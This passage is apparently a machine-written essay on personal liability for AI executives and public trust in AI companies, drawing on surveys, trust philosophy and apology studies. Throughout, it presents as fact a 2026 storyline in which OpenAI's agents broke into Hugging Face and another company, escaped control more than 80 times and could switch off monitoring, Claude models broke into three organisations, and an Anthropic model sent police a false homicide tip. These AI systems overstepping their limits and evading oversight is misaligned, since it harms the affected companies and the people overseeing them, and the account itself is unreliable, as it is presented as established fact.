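Don Blankenship's case is a better model. He ran Massey Energy, whose Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia exploded in 2010, killing 29 miners. He went to prison for a year for conspiring to break mine safety rules. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he had caused the explosion, so they could have brought the same charge if nobody had died, though they would probably never have investigated him without the explosion.

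### What could go wrong

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the Hawley–Murphy bill to holding a car maker liable because robbers used its car to get away. The objection is fair when criminals misuse an AI agent that had reasonable safeguards. It doesn't apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were OpenAI's own and no outside criminals were misusing them.

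Some Republican senators worry more about China. At Hawley's hearing in September, Joni Ernst said that "we must continue to innovate" and not fall behind, MeriTalk reported. From this point of view, personal liability is one of the milder measures because, unlike the Sanders–Casar pause, it lets companies build whatever they like if they take reasonable care.

Scapegoating is a more serious problem. In 2016 hackers stole data about 57 million Uber customers and drivers, and the company paid them to keep quiet. A jury convicted Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, of covering up the breach. At his sentencing in 2023, the judge wondered why prosecutors hadn't charged Travis Kalanick, who had been the chief executive and had known about it. An AI company could likewise blame its head of safety, who often has the least power despite having the most relevant job title. The responsible corporate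 officer doctrine partly solves this by basing liability on who had the authority to fix the problem. It can also make a scapegoat of the chief executive, as Park complained, so the penalties for people who didn't know should be small.

Personal liability might also drive careful people out of these jobs. Cautious people tend to worry most about prison, and more reckless people might replace them. Whether this happens depends on how well courts can tell careful leaders from reckless ones. If a careful leader has a 1% chance of punishment and a reckless one has a 30% chance, the law mostly discourages reckless leaders. If the offence is so vague that both have a 10% chance, the law may well discourage careful leaders more. A leader could protect herself if the law listed specific precautions, such as monitoring every test and stopping when an alert goes unexplained, and treated anyone who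 took them as having acted reasonably.

The hardest objection to answer is that people hide problems when they fear punishment. Danish air traffic controllers once reported about 15 incidents a year, because they could be punished for what they admitted. In 2001 Denmark made the reports confidential and promised not to penalise people for honest mistakes that they reported promptly. The controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year, presumably because they now reported incidents they would previously have kept quiet about.

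OpenAI itself reported the more than 80 losses of control that California now cites in its lawsuit, and a company whose executives feared prison might have concealed them. A law could follow Denmark by protecting leaders who report an incident within days, unless they had been reckless, and reserving the heaviest penalties for those who conceal one. Leaders would then risk more personally by staying silent than by reporting, provided that somebody else could find out, such as an embedded evaluator with access to the logs or a legally protected engineer who still remembered the alert.

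## Public trust: what it rests on, what surveys find, and how it is gained and lost

On 15 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman told a conference in San Francisco that the world was "right to be afraid" of AI. He also said, "The world should trust that we are going to do the right thing", according to The News International's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says world is 'right to be afraid'* (2026). His reason was that OpenAI feels the magnitude of what it is doing. The public can't check what Altman feels, so it needs another reason to trust him.

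### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance. When we trust someone, we count on their goodwill, so they can betray us. Her example of reliance is Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk. If Kant had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they were only relying on his habits.

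People can rely on an AI company without trusting it in this sense. A law firm may put confidential files into ChatGPT because a leak would cost OpenAI a fortune, whether or not anyone there wishes the firm well. This is sensible as long as OpenAI's interests match the firm's. But many of the people an AI accident could harm aren't customers, so the company has less self-interest in protecting them, and they depend more on its goodwill or the law.

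Baier also proposed testing whether trust is healthy by asking if it would survive each side learning what the other is relying on. Suppose a company publishes a 300-page safety report and counts on nobody reading it. The public would trust the company less if they knew this, so their trust fails the test.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her BBC lectures *A Question of Trust* (2002) that we should try to place trust in trustworthy people, instead of just wanting more trust. Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him for decades while he stole their money, and they would have been better off trusting him less.

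Suppose seven of ten AI companies are careful. Someone who trusts none of them is wrong more often than someone who trusts all ten, but may still be making the better choice. Trusting a careless company might contribute to a catastrophe, while distrusting a careful one might delay a useful medicine. In *Trust Is the Missing Ingredient in the AI Revolution*, Leibner suggests asking only whether we trust someone enough for the task at hand.

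### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995) proposed a model of trust that management researchers still use. They defined trust as being willing to make yourself vulnerable to what someone else does, whether or not you can monitor or control them. In their model, people decide how far to trust someone by judging three things:

- **Ability** is whether the person has the skills for this particular job.
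- **Benevolence** is whether the person wants to do you good, apart from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is whether the person sticks to principles that you find acceptable, so faithfully keeping a bad promise doesn't count.

Some people are also more trusting by temperament. Whether someone takes a risk depends on how large the risk seems as well as on how much they trust the other party. People need much less trust to let ChatGPT plan a holiday than they would need to let OpenAI test hacking agents unsupervised.

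In August 2026 Amodei wrote that the public's hostility to AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). He thought that ordinary people had for decades suspected companies, governments and the technology industry of always looking for new ways to cheat them. He doubted that public relations could help, but said that "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that might.

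A cure would be excellent evidence of ability and some evidence of benevolence, but little evidence of integrity, since a drug company can cure one disease and hide the side effects of another drug. The public already seems to accept that AI companies are able. In a May 2026 survey of 2,064 American adults by CBS News and YouGov, the doubts were mainly about benevolence. Majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine, but larger majorities thought they wanted to gain more power for themselves and to replace human workers (CBS News, *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026).

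### What the surveys find

In November 2026 the Pew Research Center asked Americans how much confidence they had in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests. Ludwig (2026) reports in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* that a third had at least a fair amount. Only 4% had a great deal and 22% had none at all, according to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026). The share with at least a fair amount of confidence was 75% for the military, 52% for journalists and 38% for business leaders in general. It was 77% for scientists in an earlier survey, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (2026).

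Ludwig writes that technology leaders scored lower than the other groups in the survey, but the detailed results put technology leaders at 33% and elected officials at 32%. Pew asked 1,754 adults about technology leaders, which gives a margin of error of 2.6 points. So Americans trust technology leaders about as little as elected officials, and the survey can't show which group they trust less.

Gallup and Bentley University instead asked Americans whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2026, 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. In a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults in March 2026, 76% said businesses weren't open enough about how they use AI, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But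 most businesses that use AI don't build it, so people in both polls may have been thinking of their bank or their employer rather than an AI company.

On 6 May 2026, the polling company Morning Consult showed 1,048 American adults a list of statements about US AI companies. 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are "generally credible and trustworthy", which Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, calls a red flag. But only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement.

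Surveys about named leaders find much more distrust, and they contradict each other. In August 2026, Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 for CNBC, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*). A majority distrusted all nine leaders listed. In May, the polling company co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters for their opinions of eight executives. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) gives the share with a positive view of each minus the share with a negative one. The table combines these results with figures from Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*.

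| Leader | Young adults who distrust him, August | Voters' net opinion of him, May |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 65% | −3 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 69% | −51 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 71% | −66 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 76% | −33 |

Amodei does much better than Altman among voters and worse among young adults. The two polls differ in respondents' ages, the question and the date, and the agents' break-ins became public between them. Another likely reason is that few people know who Amodei is, and people asked whether they trust a stranger with a dangerous technology will probably say no. In Morning Consult's regular surveys in March and April 2026, 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic, compared with 44% for OpenAI.

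When people could answer "don't know", 17% trusted Anthropic and 9% didn't. About two-thirds of those with an opinion therefore trusted the company, compared with 58% for OpenAI. Similarly, Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th for reputation among 100 prominent companies, according to Axios (2026). But few people know Anthropic, and those who do may like it partly because they chose to use its products. The CNBC poll therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of young Americans have considered Amodei's record and rejected it.

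People also answer differently about a product and the industry behind it. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of Britons surveyed had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 50% for the large technology companies. But in Laughlin's figures, Britons who trust ChatGPT outnumber those who distrust it by 11 percentage points. The margin is 18 points in the United States and 80 in Nigeria.

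International surveys seem to conflict, perhaps because people can like a tool more while trusting the company that makes it less. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in technology companies fell by 3 points worldwide going into 2026 in a survey by the public relations firm Edelman. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 59% of people in an Ipsos survey thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024.

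People can use AI more while trusting AI brands less. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, while average trust in AI brands fell after October 2025. Long before chatbots, O'Neill noticed that people who told pollsters they didn't trust doctors or the water company still took the medicine and drank the water. In Britain, daily users are the only group in which more people like AI companies than dislike them. But people who dislike the companies presumably avoid their products, so we can't infer that using AI makes people trust its makers.

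Americans also have little confidence in the people who would regulate AI leaders. In the co/efficient poll, 58% wanted more federal regulation of AI, but 83% didn't trust Congress to regulate it responsibly. Of the young adults in the CNBC poll, 40% wanted the federal government to set the rules, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and only 8% wanted no regulation. So most people who distrust AI leaders are asking for outside rules rather than better leaders.

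### What a kept promise is worth

Surveys measure how much people trust leaders, but they are a poor guide to whether those leaders deserve trust. What leaders do after making a promise is a better guide, though some promises are a much better test than others.

Suppose there are 1,000 honest leaders and 1,000 dishonest ones, and we can't tell them apart. Each makes ten promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing a report every year. Honest leaders keep each promise 99% of the time, and dishonest ones keep it 95% of the time, since breaking it would gain them little. After ten promises, about 904 honest leaders and 599 dishonest ones still have perfect records. The probability that a leader with a perfect record is honest is therefore 904 out of 1,503, or about 60%, up from 50% before the first promise.

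Suppose instead that each leader makes one promise that would be very expensive to keep, such as cancelling a profitable model if it fails a safety test, and the model fails. If 90% of the honest leaders and 20% of the dishonest ones keep their word, 900 honest leaders and 200 dishonest ones will cancel their models. A leader who cancels then has a 900 in 1,100 chance of being honest, or 82%. A leader would have to keep 37 easy promises to provide as much evidence.

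These percentages are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures. A kept promise is good evidence of honesty only if a dishonest leader would probably have broken it. A clever swindler keeps every small promise so that people trust him with something large, as Madoff did when he paid clients who asked for their money back.

Amodei's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits was expensive, so it is good evidence that he meant what he had said about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's pledge to pause training could have provided similar evidence, but the company replaced it in February 2026. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI less than it first seemed, so it is weaker evidence.

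### Why trust falls faster than it rises

In the same example, keeping one easy promise raises the probability that a leader is honest from 50% to 51%. Breaking it lowers the probability to 17%, because only 10 of the 1,000 honest leaders break such a promise, compared with 50 of the dishonest ones. He would then have to keep 40 easy promises in a row to get back to 50%. So people may not be unfair when they remember one broken promise longer than dozens of kept ones.

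The psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) found a similar imbalance in how people react to news. He asked 103 students to imagine living near a nuclear power plant and to rate how much 45 possible news stories would change their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as officials lying about a safety problem, had much larger effects than good news, such as a year without an accident.

Slovic suggested several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. An accident or a lie is a definite event that newspapers can report, while years of careful work produce nothing to write about. People also find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. And distrust tends to last because it makes people avoid the contact that could change their minds.

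The only good news that had a powerful effect on the students' trust was that local citizens and environmentalists had joined a board that monitored the plant and had the legal power to shut it down. Giving outsiders access without that power had much less effect. The outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic can look and report but can't shut anything down, so this evidence suggests they may do less for public trust than the companies hope.

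Slovic's students were reacting to imaginary headlines, and the imbalance varies between people. George Cvetkovich and colleagues (2002) found that people who already trusted the managers of a nuclear plant interpreted news about it more favourably than people who didn't. This should worry AI companies, because most Americans start out with little trust in them.

Americans' trust in AI brands was already falling by April 2026, before anyone had heard of the break-in at Hugging Face, so the year's accidents can't fully explain the low figures. Laughlin points to layoffs, deepfakes and harm to chatbot users' mental health. In the May survey, 38% agreed that AI companies' products threaten jobs, and 20% that there is a real risk they will end human civilisation. If most people distrust AI leaders because of jobs and fake videos, a leader who explains his plan for controlling superintelligence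 isn't addressing their concerns.

### When an apology works

Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) tested whether people regain more trust by apologising or by denying they did anything wrong. Participants watched a recorded job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. Some heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had broken them on purpose. She then either apologised or denied it.

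The apology worked better when the accusation concerned her competence, and the denial worked better when it concerned her integrity. The usual explanation is that people know even a good accountant makes mistakes, so an apology suggests that she will learn. But they assume that an honest accountant never cheats, so when she admits to cheating once, they conclude that she is dishonest.

The danger in this advice is that denial also helps guilty people regain trust. The experiment measured how much trust people regained, not whether they deserved it. But when evidence of guilt turned up later, people who had denied the accusation were trusted less than those who had apologised. Denial is therefore risky for a leader whose company keeps detailed logs, since they may contain such evidence.

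OpenAI has mostly responded to its accidents as if they were failures of competence. It wrote that the warnings before the Hugging Face attack "should have" led it to act earlier. After its agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites, it admitted that its response was "not good enough". If OpenAI was slow because its staff misunderstood what they were seeing, Kim's results suggest that such admissions will help. But if people come to believe that it understood and hoped nobody would notice, they will take the same admissions as confessions of dishonesty.

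The facts about Hugging Face don't show whether the decision in June to let the test continue was an honest misjudgement. People could also have known they were taking a risk with other companies' computers and gone ahead because stopping was inconvenient. It would help if OpenAI published who knew what, and when, because a better apology can't settle the question.

Altman has denied the accusations about his honesty, which Kim's results suggest is the better response. The company's response to the three safety researchers it dismissed was less effective, because it denied punishing them for raising concerns but wouldn't say what they had done. In a similar experiment, Donald Ferrin and colleagues (2007) found that refusing to comment worked about as badly as an apology or a denial, whichever was worse for that kind of accusation. People seem to make an unfavorable guess when they aren't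 given an explanation.

### How companies scored on earlier promises

AI companies made eight public commitments to the White House in 2023, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept them, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on this.

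A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the required protection. The company may still have protected its weights, and it has some reason to keep the details of its security from thieves. But outsiders have no reason to trust a promise they can't check, even if the company keeps it. Wang and colleagues therefore recommended that companies state how they are meeting each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

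The scores also weren't a forecast. OpenAI had the best record of the 16, and the following summer it lost control of its agents. Most of the commitments were easy to keep, so a high score is weak evidence that a company will keep harder ones. A low score is more informative, because a company that doesn't keep an easy promise in public probably won't keep a hard one in private.

Later scorecards had more demanding criteria and lower grades. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had independent experts grade eight companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, so it isn't neutral, but it published its criteria and the evidence behind the grades.

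The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers helped to create, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect harder questions and a different set of companies, but some companies included in both years disclosed less in 2025.

### Who made the incidents public

How the public learned of a problem can matter as much as the problem. The table lists some of the main revelations of 2026.

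| What people learned | Who made it public first |
|---|---|
| An AI agent had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI then identified the agents as its own |
| Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests | Anthropic |
| An Anthropic model had sent the police a false tip about a homicide | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents had escaped again in September | OpenAI |
| Agents could switch off OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI |
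| A new technique made Astra's reasoning harder to see | The Information |
| OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI and Anthropic wanted control over what evaluators published | Reuters |

The companies revealed most of the accidents themselves, while reporters revealed most of the decisions. This fits the research on apologies, because an accident looks like a failure of competence, which a company can admit and promise to fix. A choice to make a model harder to monitor, or to restrict what evaluators may publish, raises questions about the company's values. The list is biased because it can't include anything that nobody has revealed.

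The companies deserve some credit for these disclosures, but how much depends on whether the incidents would have become public anyway. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI might have expected someone to trace the agents to OpenAI. A dishonest company would probably have confessed in that position too. Anthropic's announcement is better evidence of candour if the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins, because Anthropic could then have kept them secret.

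California's law also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Those reports are confidential, so telling the public was still a choice, but the companies knew that officials would learn of some incidents anyway.

Some disclosures were incomplete at first. According to Gioino, the agents that attacked Hugging Face later turned out to have broken into a second company. OpenAI may just have needed time to read the logs. But each new revelation makes people wonder what else is coming, so a company that publishes early should say which parts of its account are unfinished.

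Companies sometimes confirm in a technical document what reporters have revealed. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI said at Astra's launch that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Experts will find a sentence like that, but most of the public will hear about it from a newspaper, if at all.

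### Whether the warnings are good for business

Many people suspect that leaders who warn about AI are trying to protect their market. Cheaper models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese, are catching up with the products of OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at just over four months. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that this was "very suspicious timing" for American companies to call for a slowdown. Warnings may also appeal to investors, because a product that sounds frightening can also sound powerful.

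The organisations that scrutinise AI companies also face suspicion. Olson reports that sceptics point to personal and financial ties between Anthropic and METR, an evaluator Anthropic has praised, and that competitors might not accept METR as a judge. Many safety organisations employ former OpenAI or Anthropic staff and take money from donors who worry about human extinction. This is partly unavoidable, because few people understand these systems without having worked on them. But people who already distrust the companies have little reason to be reassured by former employees.

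The best reply is that the fear predates the business. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he spoke freely about the danger, and Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. Warnings also work against the companies' interests, since they invite regulation and give prosecutors something to quote. Stock markets around the world fell on the Monday after four companies endorsed a possible pause.

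Even the critics mostly accept that the companies' fear is sincere. Loke thinks the companies have "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes many of their views on safety are very genuinely held, but doesn't want to let them form a "safety cartel". The companies can be sincere about the risks and still benefit when people believe them.

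The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in 1983. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the ban because it removed their legal competition. The bootleggers' profits gave legislators a reason to look closely at how the law was written, without proving the Baptists wrong about drink. In AI, the same person may support a law both because they think it is right and because it would reduce competition.

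Third parties can remove a downloadable model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and nobody can recall the copies. Catherine Flick, who teaches ethics at the University of Staffordshire, thinks the harm from these modified models outweighs their usefulness to researchers. She has no AI company to protect, so people who distrust Altman can consider the argument without relying on him.

We can learn something about a leader's motives by looking at who would bear the burden of the rules he supports. OpenAI reportedly backs a push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. That might make the world safer, but a leader who cared only about market share would support it just as much, so we can infer almost nothing from it about Altman's sincerity. His support for the FRONTIER Act's compulsory evaluators is more informative, because they would examine OpenAI too. It would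 be more informative still if he backed a rule that let somebody else stop OpenAI's largest training run while its competitors continued theirs.
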